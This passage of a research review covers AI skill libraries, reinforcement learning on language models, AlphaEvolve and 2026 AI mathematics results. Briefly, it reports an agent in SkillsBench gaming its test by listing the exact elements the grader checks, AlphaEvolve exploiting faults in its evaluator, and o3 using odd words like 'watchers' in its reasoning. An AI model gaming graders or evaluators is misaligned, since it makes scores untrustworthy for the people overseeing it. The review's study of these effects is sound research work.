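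Xu and colleagues compared the methods at equal cost, counting output tokens more heavily than input tokens because model providers charge more for output. EvoLib solved 77.4 percent of problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, compared with 74.2 percent for choosing the best of many independent attempts. On the 148 programming tasks, the figures were 40.8 and 37.2 percent. On a set of competitive programming problems, EvoLib tied at 70.0 percent with a method that combines and refines solutions without a library.

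The EvoLib paper also repeated the most informative test from the LEGO-Prover audit, using the programming tasks. EvoLib performed worse when each task had its own library than when all tasks shared one, and the gap was larger at high budgets. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found the opposite with LEGO-Prover. The 148 programming tasks may have more in common than the 12 proofs, and a shared library has more opportunities to help when there are more tasks. Weighting and consolidation may also matter, since removing either one reduced EvoLib's performance.

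In these tests, EvoLib returned to the same problems many times. Xu and colleagues also tested it on 60 planning tasks, allowing one attempt at each. It completed 72.8 percent, compared with 62.8 percent for the same model without a library and 65.0 percent for Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps rewriting a single set of notes. This is better evidence that what EvoLib learns on one task helps with another. On simulated science experiments, however, it beat the best competing method by less than one point.

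EvoLib did worse on the programming tasks with only skills or only insights than with both, so reusable code explains only part of its success. Counting the stored functions that later solutions call would show how large that part is.

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of discarding entries. A language model proposed predicates and operators for a planning program that played two kinds of simple grid game, BabyAI and Zelda. An operator describes an action, such as picking up a key, along with the conditions it requires and its effects.

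Their system, the Curator, tests each proposal by playing the game. It picks some goals that the proposal might make achievable and some that the system could already achieve, then makes plans and carries them out. It keeps a proposal only if the improvement outweighs a penalty for making the library larger. Before moving to a new environment, it also removes entries that are unreliable, redundant or too specific. For example, it kept an operator for walking to an object and grabbing it, but discarded one for picking up an object at one particular position.

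For comparison, the researchers built a version called the Hoarder, which had the same source of proposals and the same reliability checks but kept every proposal that worked. In environments that neither version had seen during training, the Curator succeeded 47 percent of the time in BabyAI and 48 percent in Zelda, while the Hoarder succeeded 3 and 6 percent of the time. Because both versions got their proposals in the same way, the difference must come from selection. The likely reason is that each extra operator gives the planner another choice at every step, which widens the search, a drawback that Ellis and colleagues described.

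The Curator also did better in unseen environments than WorldCoder, an existing system that writes code for each environment and keeps all of it. WorldCoder's final library was 2.3 times as large as the Curator's in BabyAI and 1.6 times as large in Zelda, and took more tokens to build. But WorldCoder was better at transferring what it had learned from one Zelda environment to the next.

Every system failed one BabyAI test, in which the player had to put one object next to another and then do the same with a second pair. During training, the language model had proposed only practice goals about single objects or the player itself. The planning language could express the predicate "next to", but no practice goal could show that it was useful, so the Curator had no basis for keeping it even if the model proposed it. Go programs that learn by self-play have a similar weakness.

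The study used only two kinds of game, with three runs of each, and Dai and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Coding agents can now load "skills", folders of written instructions that sometimes include scripts or reference material. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, count about two million skills in public collections. They tested 18 combinations of language model and agent software on 87 practical tasks, with and without skills that contributors had taken from public collections or written from their own expertise. These skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent.

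Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference and chose skills of above-average quality, so the average gain on ordinary work is probably smaller than the gain they measured.

With three of the combinations, they tested skills that the agents had written themselves. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote a skill for it, with instructions not to solve the task. In a new session, the agent attempted the task with only that skill available. The success rates, in percent, were:

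| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Li and colleagues examined some of the runs in detail and found several causes. In 10 of 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened its skill. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the time needed for the task. In another task, the agent wrote in its skill that a 3D scan used millimetres, and its answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The clearest success came from a form of cheating, in which the agent listed the exact page elements the grader would check.

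An agent that never opens its skills has the same task and information as an agent with no skills, so the unopened skills can't explain why it did worse. The runs were also chosen for their extreme results and may not be typical. Even the millimetre example is uncertain, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the grader to accept that interpretation. The drop of 8 to 12 points therefore partly reflects how the experiment was set up.

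Other figures suggest a smaller drop. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills reduced success by an average of 1.3 points in an earlier version of SkillsBench. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a drop of 2.6 points on the same benchmark. None of these results shows a benefit from simply asking an agent to write a skill first.

*Skill∞* also tests skills that a program has optimised, starting from a generic skill. The agent succeeded 60.7 percent of the time with these skills, 56.4 percent with curated skills and 45.5 percent with none. Automatically written skills can therefore match or exceed curated ones, but writing them takes more than one attempt. The optimised skills are specific to their tasks, so this result doesn't show that they would help with new tasks.

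The same is true of the self-written skills in SkillsBench. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent writes each skill after seeing the task and uses it immediately. A test of a reusable library would require the agent to write its skills before seeing the tasks.

A large library also makes it harder for agents to choose the right skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used a collection of 34,000 skills. The benefit of curated skills fell substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which ones to load, and fell further when the experimenters added irrelevant skills from the collection.

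### When the model could write the skill again

A stored function helps more when the model is less likely to write it correctly again. Suppose a test can identify correct versions. If the model succeeds in 9 out of 10 attempts, it needs about 1.1 attempts on average, so a stored copy saves almost nothing. If it succeeds in only 1 out of 1,000, a stored copy saves about 1,000 attempts on average each time a task needs the function. Measured in description length, the savings are about 0.15 bits in the first case and 10 bits in the second.

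DreamCoder began with 20 primitives for lists, so even *filter* was hard to find and worth storing. A language model has already learned to write most common functions, so it gains little from storing its test for prime numbers, just as DreamCoder would gain little from adding a second name for something that already has a short one.

Storing a function might still reduce computation, but only if the model uses it often. Suppose the system includes a 100-token function in the prompts for 1,000 problems. The model then reads 100,000 extra tokens. If three solutions use the function, the model writes about 300 fewer tokens. Better retrieval would reduce the extra reading, but creating, testing and searching the library also take computation.

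A stored skill is more likely to help if it contains information the model lacks or wouldn't otherwise use. In one SkillsBench task, agents must identify rivers at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistics and succeeded 1.9 percent of the time. The curated skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard method of the US Geological Survey, and showed how to call it in Python. With this skill, agents succeeded 68.5 percent of the time. The models had probably been trained on text describing this method and could write the code, so the skill may have helped mainly by specifying which method to use.

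In SkillsBench, curated skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7 points). Li and colleagues suggest that skills help more with specialised procedures that are rare in pretraining data. If so, LEGO-Prover and TroVE were applied to mathematics, a field where a library could add relatively little.

A skill can also record what the system has learned by acting. The Curator's operators had passed tests in the game, and EvoLib's entries came from solutions it had attempted and scored. The agents in SkillsBench had to write their skills without solving the task, so they could draw only on what they already knew and what they saw in the files. This may help explain why their skills were less useful. But testing alone doesn't make an entry reusable, since Isabelle had verified LEGO-Prover's lemmas and the Hoarder kept only proposals that worked.

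Researchers could measure these effects separately by deleting each stored entry and asking the model to recreate it from its description, with the same computing budget. If the model usually succeeds, the entry can save only computation. If it fails without access to the environment but succeeds after trying the task again, the entry records experience.

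## Reinforcement learning on pretrained models: does the training data set the limit?

A code library adds little when a language model can already write the functions in it. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead, so it might add abilities that the model did not gain from pretraining.

Sceptics claim that reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model can already produce. On this view, it makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but the base model could solve any problem the trained model solves, given a realistic number of extra attempts. Further training would then add no new concepts, and the pretraining data would set the limit.

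The claim is about training with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on the model's code. It doesn't cover systems like AlphaZero, which had no pretraining.

### Pass@k

A single attempt at each problem shows what a model usually does, but it misses problems that the model solves only occasionally. Researchers therefore measure *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

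pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.1 percent of attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64 percent. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts has about the same chance in ten attempts. A large number of attempts, k, therefore reveals abilities that rarely show in a single attempt. Comparing two models at small and large k helps to distinguish whether a model can solve a problem from how reliably it does so.

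Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from samples. They could make k attempts and record whether any succeeded, but this gives only a yes or a no for each problem and varies a lot between runs. The standard method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from these n would include a correct one:

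1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. This estimate is right on average. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the first formula gives 0.44, and that method is too low on average.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

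In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion. The six sets of problems ranged from school arithmetic to AIME24, the 2024 questions from a difficult American competition. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, but the starting models for those tests had usually already received some training on instructions.

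The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On a set of problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

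| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the success rate for single attempts, but the final model solved about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

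The results are less uniform than Yue and colleagues' summary that base models consistently win at large k. They compared six training algorithms, and models trained with three of them scored between 69.2 and 69.7 percent at k = 256 on the 821 test problems, slightly above the base model. On an easier set, all six trained models scored slightly above it. These differences are too small to show that training added anything, but they make it harder to argue that reinforcement learning always narrows what a model can solve.

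Training on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A model of the same size trained this way beat its base model at every number of attempts, k. A network of this size can therefore represent more than the base model had learned, so its representational capacity did not set the limit on reinforcement learning.

### Problems with no successful attempts

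One cause of the limit lies in the arithmetic of the training. Many of these experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then calculates its *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative one less probable. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each failure is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attempts teach the model nothing.

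A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts will probably count as solvable at k = 1,024. But fewer than one in 100 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, so training on the problem rarely has any effect.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this with a small amount of outside help. First, they gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 problems that were hard for it or that it had failed to solve. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. They repeated this process for three rounds.

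Cai and colleagues tested five models on three sets of mathematics problems. On average, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the base models, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Evidently, a few examples can greatly expand the range of problems a model can solve. But the solutions came from a teacher, so this doesn't show that a model can expand its abilities through its own attempts.

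### Training for longer

NVIDIA's ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") argued in 2025 that most experiments had stopped too early. It reported that a model trained for long enough could solve some problems that the starting model failed in every attempt.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the same kind of training, explains how to keep a long run productive. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 hours of processor time on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. They skipped problems on which the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, which helped preserve variety in its answers. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a more recent copy so the model could move further from where it began.

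The average success rate for single attempts rose by 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Reweighting could also produce these gains, so they don't show whether the training data sets the limit. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so some of what the long training drew out may have come from that larger model.

Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training went on, but their run used only 2,000 mathematics problems. Both results could be right if the variety of problems matters as much as the length of training. Testing this would require a long run on varied problems, starting from a base model with no teacher.

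### Learning to combine known functions

It is hard to know which skills a large pretrained model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided part of this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that alter character strings, with meaningless names such as func_16, and taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to apply each function from its name alone.

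In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning on problems that nested one function inside another, such as func_2(func_16(x)). They gave the model no definitions or worked solutions and rewarded only a correct final string. They then tested the model on functions they had left out of this stage.

Although the model was trained only on pairs in this stage, its accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 percent on functions nested three deep and from 1 to 15 percent on functions nested four deep. A second model, trained only on single functions in this stage, stayed near zero at both depths. A third model was trained to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs, without reinforcement learning, and never exceeded 2.6 percent at depth three.

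The model had learned something more general than a list of pairs but short of a fully general rule. It solved 64 percent of pairs, as we would expect if each step succeeded 80 percent of the time. At that rate, it should have solved 51 percent of problems at depth three and 41 percent at depth four. Its actual success rate fell much faster, perhaps partly because repeated changes produce strings that are harder to process.

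The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that already knew the basic steps of Countdown but had practised combining functions only on strings scored 35 percent on Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and drew each solution as a tree. For example, (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) has one addition on each branch, while 2 × (3 + (4 × 5)) has its remaining operations nested on the right. The models generalised to problems with more numbers and to trees of unfamiliar shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on trees with most of the operations on the right, so knowing the operations did not make every combination equally easy to find.

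For models to learn to combine skills, their practice problems have to require it. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately and often scored above 69 percent on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern, and finds that practising combined tasks improves the individual skills as well. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models in *OMEGA* rarely combined skills because their training never rewarded it.

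*OMEGA* also tested problems that required a different kind of strategy from the ones practised. Accuracy on these stayed near zero in most settings.

### What earlier training has to supply

Yuan and colleagues invented the functions, but nesting them was not a new idea, and their Llama model had probably seen a great deal of code in which one function calls another. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) raises this objection, noting that a large pretrained model may already contain patterns of combination that reinforcement learning only amplifies.

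*Select and Improve* (2026) tested how much experience combining calculations a model needs before reinforcement learning helps. Its problems chained calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values. The model could already do each calculation separately. Reinforcement learning substantially improved its performance on problems with three to five parts if its earlier training had included two-part examples, but produced no improvement if that training had included no chained examples.

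The paper describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. A likely explanation is that the practice problems differed in difficulty. Yuan's model practised on pairs, some of which it could already solve, while the model in *Select and Improve* started with chains of three or more. If it never completed one, it had nothing to learn from. Repeating the second experiment with two-part practice problems would test this.

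*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar result for string functions nested four deep. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 percent, even at twice the token budget. After a warm-up on combined examples, models began reinforcement learning at about 40 percent and reached about 50 percent. When the problems used only functions that preserve string length, accuracy went from 48 to about 61 percent.

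*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* studies a model that simplifies expressions in an artificial grammar through a series of basic steps. Reinforcement learning combined short chains of steps, which the base model produced only weakly, into complete procedures. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which appears to be a workshop version of the same study, reports that the model reused these procedures. Some procedures collapsed a sequence of steps into one, and others carried out several independent steps at once. Training by imitation also produced many new shortcuts, but a large share were invalid.

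In this study too, the procedures emerged only if pretraining had shown how the basic steps fit together into a simplification, not just the steps themselves. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* likewise found that adding an intermediate stage of training before reinforcement learning improved performance on hard, unfamiliar problems by 10.8 percent over reinforcement learning alone, for the same amount of computation.

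Early training can also affect later learning in ways that ordinary measures of a base model miss. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on sequences of operations on a *stack*, a list from which the last item added is the first removed. For example, adding A and B, removing an item and adding C leaves A and C. This data made up about 1 percent of the training. They then trained the models on billions of tokens of ordinary text, followed by a short period of supervised training on questions.

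These models predicted text about as well as models trained without the stack data, and slightly worse at the larger size. But they did better on questions that required several dependent steps, by up to 3.9 points out of 100. Similar data based on a *queue*, which removes the oldest item first, did not help. The stack data didn't help either when it came after the ordinary text instead of before.

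These experiments suggest that the order of training matters as well as its content. Two base models that look equally good can differ in what they are able to learn next. However, the largest models had only 360 million weights, and the final stage was not reinforcement learning.

The 2026 experiments show that reinforcement learning can build reliable procedures that the starting model almost never completes, so it does more than repeat complete solutions from that model. But none of the controlled experiments shows it adding a missing component skill, and it stalls when no attempt succeeds. Researchers still disagree about whether earlier training must include examples of combining skills, or only skills that are easy enough to combine by chance.

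Most of the controlled evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. New mathematical results from language models are also relevant, but they aren't enough on their own to distinguish what a model learned in pretraining from what it learned later.

### What pass@k cannot settle

Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random is right in 0.1 percent of attempts, the same success rate as in the earlier example. With 1,024 attempts at each question, random guessing would therefore get at least one correct answer on about 64 percent of the questions.

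To guard against this, Yue and colleagues removed questions that the base model could occasionally answer without written reasoning, and found a similar pattern in the 18 of 30 that remained. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six questions, and the trained model to four of six. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing is less likely to work because a program has to pass every test.

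Even people who read the solutions can miss errors. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's answers as an example of correct reasoning. The question is how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. The model writes down a correct equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so the model gets the right answer, 73.

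A finite number of attempts also cannot show that a model is unable to solve a problem, as Qu noted. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts still has about an 8 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Across hundreds of problems, some will appear newly solvable or newly unsolvable by chance alone.

More attempts would not remove the difficulty, because a language model gives nearly every string some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution with enough attempts. AlphaZero's random starting network could have played a superhuman game by chance, but that does not mean it had any skill at chess. Whether the training data sets the limit may therefore depend on how many attempts we count as realistic.

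Reweighting can also produce large gains in pass@k. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing all 40 is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so all 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate at each step to 90 percent, the chance of a complete solution becomes 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent, and pass@256 rises to about 98 percent.

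The trained model in this example can now solve a problem that was out of reach, though it has learned no new kind of step. Whether this is reweighting or a new ability depends on whether we count kinds of step or solved problems. In the terms used for DreamCoder, the expressive span is unchanged, but finding a solution takes far less search. Pass@k measures the change in search and doesn't show whether the model has formed a new concept that it can reuse.

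### Internal states for unnamed algorithms

Researchers can look for reusable concepts more directly by examining a model's internal activity. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models descriptions of programs to write, then blocked access to the description once a model had read the whole prompt. The strongest models could often still write a correct program, so they must have stored the information they needed in their internal state at later positions in the prompt.

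The researchers tested whether this state had separate parts for what the program does and which programming language it uses. For example, they can take the difference between the states for a program that multiplies digits and one that adds them, and average it over several languages. They then add this average to the state for adding digits in a language left out of the average. If the function has its own reusable representation, the model should write a multiplication program in that language. Such edits usually worked in the models chosen for the main tests. The researchers could also combine separate edits for function and language, even when the prompt specified neither.

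These functions had familiar names, so the model may have already learned representations of them in pretraining. Christensen and colleagues therefore also tested algorithms with no common name, made up of arbitrary sequences of steps. They showed a model one program that carried out such an algorithm, copied the model's resulting state into a prompt with no example, and only then specified a different programming language. The model often wrote a correct program in the new language.

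In one comparison that kept the language the same, Gemma-4-31B copied a visible example exactly in 39 of 40 cases. With only the transferred state, it wrote 32 correct programs out of 40, none of them identical to the example, so the state did not simply contain the example's text. But RWKV-7, which has a different architecture, reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases, so not every successful transfer is evidence of abstraction.

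In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on an invented algorithm called "vantril", written only in Python. The models could then write it in some other languages. Because fine-tuning changed the weights, the models kept what they had learned, whereas the first experiment created a temporary state within one prompt.

This is good evidence that a language model can turn a new procedure into a unit and combine it with other things it has learned, as closure requires. It doesn't show that the model has gone beyond its starting vocabulary, because the new algorithms consist of ordinary programming steps. The researchers also selected the models and algorithms on which their method worked best.

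Christensen and colleagues' method could help settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, although they did not study it themselves. Researchers could record a model's states before and after it practises nested functions, and check whether a combination acquires a state that transfers to new problems. A rise in accuracy would not be enough to show that it had. In a small artificial version of the task, two networks predicted their data equally well, but combined edits succeeded in 99 percent of trials with one and 9 percent with the other. The second network may have stored the information elsewhere.

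Researchers can also look for new concepts in a model's written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" in ways that don't fit their ordinary English meanings. Such a word might be an abstraction that names a step the model often takes, or a habit that persisted through training because it never reduced the model's reward.

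*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only correct answers does not ensure that the written reasoning contributes to them. The paper measures this contribution by cutting the reasoning off at different points and checking how much the model's answer changes. Researchers could test the strange words similarly, by deleting each one or replacing it with an ordinary paraphrase and checking whether the model still solves the problem.

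## AlphaEvolve and the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026

AM changed short Lisp definitions by rule and used heuristics to recognise interesting results. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) also improve programs through repeated changes, but a language model proposes the changes and a separate program scores the results.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. On a grid with three positions along each axis, a *cap set* is a collection of points with no three on a straight line, where a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the opposite side. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until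 FunSearch found one with 512. The researchers wrote the program that built the set one point at a time, and the language model rewrote only the function that decided which points to try first.

AlphaEvolve applies the same method to longer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop:

1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an *evaluator*, which is code that runs a program and scores it.
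2. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes changed versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each version.
5. The best correct versions join the database, ready for later prompts.

AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety in the database, for example by evolving several populations separately.

### What the language model adds to the search

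Both AM and AlphaEvolve build on their own earlier results, but they differ at each step:

| Step | AM | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | The program picks a task from its agenda | A person sets the problem |
| Proposing a change | Rules weaken, restrict, combine or repeat definitions | A language model rewrites code after reading earlier programs |
| Judging the result | Heuristics estimate how interesting it is | The evaluator returns a score |
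| Continuing | The new concept gets its own slots to fill | High-scoring programs go into later prompts |

EURISKO could rarely make useful changes to more than a few lines of code at a time. FunSearch could evolve 10 to 20 lines and AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds, according to a comparison by AlphaEvolve's developers, reproduced in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025).

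A language model can make longer changes because it has learned which pieces of code belong together. Suppose an improvement requires five symbols to change at once, and each has 50 possible replacements. Random choice needs 50⁵ (312.5 million) attempts on average to find the right combination. A language model that gives each correct replacement a probability of one in four needs 4⁵ (1,024). These figures leave out the choice of which symbols to change, where a model's knowledge should also help.

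Georgiev and colleagues measured part of this effect by running AlphaEvolve with a strong language model and a cheaper one. On a fairly easy problem about inequalities, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, so it was still more economical. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety. Even the cheaper model has learned a great deal about code, so the comparison doesn't show how much either model improves on random changes.

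AlphaEvolve's best-known early results were small numerical improvements on problems that people had studied for decades. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications, so applying it at two levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve also arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one; the previous record was 592.

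### How the form of a problem affected success

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it made small improvements on 23.

Success depended heavily on what the researchers asked AlphaEvolve to write. In one example, the goal is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. A traditional search adds and removes links, but AlphaEvolve can instead write a program that generates the network. This favours regular structures, which helps because a short program can describe the best network but may not be able to describe many of the poor ones where a traditional search gets stuck.

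The researchers usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one slow call to the language model could lead to millions of fast trials. Georgiev and colleagues say this produced much better results than asking for a solution directly, although the search programs were hard to interpret.

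For other problems, they wanted a single construction that worked at every size. A *Kakeya set* contains a line in every direction. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small ones in grids where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, and scored each program on many large primes at once. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, this is 697 of the 2,197 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement was only in the small remainder. Another system, Deep Think, proved formulas for the sizes of such sets. A third, AlphaProof, translated one of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

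AlphaEvolve's results also depended on how the score was defined. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than counting the touching pairs, which would have given no credit for a near miss. AlphaEvolve also sometimes exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem, as EURISKO had done with its own scoring system.

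A single sentence of advice could also change the outcome. A *Nikodym set* is a set of grid points such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. On a q-by-q grid, AlphaEvolve first found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, and it eventually found several. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, these are about 94,000 and 1.03 million points. The hint contained no method, and AlphaEvolve could already express the smaller sets, so the first run was limited by its search.

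Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve always did much better with a user who was an expert in the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People therefore still did much of the work of choosing a representation, as they had when EURISKO's representation of chip designs changed from charge carriers to tiles.

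### The Erdős problems in September 2026

By 2026, language models were also proving general statements, which AlphaEvolve was not designed to do. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and AI companies had announced solutions to several without saying how many others their systems had failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured a success rate on 68 conjectures that were open in August and that Thomas Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean.

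OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra resolved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

One of the three additional results answers a question Erdős asked in 1931 about how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different total. Powers of two such as {1, 2, 4, 8} have this property, with a largest number equal to half of 2⁴. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known sets had reduced the largest number to about 22 percent of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as we like.

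Astra's proof builds a sequence of matrices whose determinants approach zero. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated the argument in terms of lattices, which are regularly spaced arrangements of points, and found this more natural. A person therefore chose the concepts that made the proof easier to follow, though lattices were not new either.

The benchmark's format also favours existing vocabulary. Adamczewski and Bloom could include only conjectures that they could state with definitions from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, or with short additions. A missing library entry can also make a proof far longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points in the plane, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was longer mainly because it had to prove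 a deep theorem that the paper could cite but Mathlib lacked.

The September scores soon became a poor guide to how many of the problems AI could solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

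*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the claims. OpenAI says 63 percent of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27 percent are solved in special cases. Seventy-eight of the results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes the claim that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. If correct, this result also settles one of the 68 conjectures in Epoch's benchmark.

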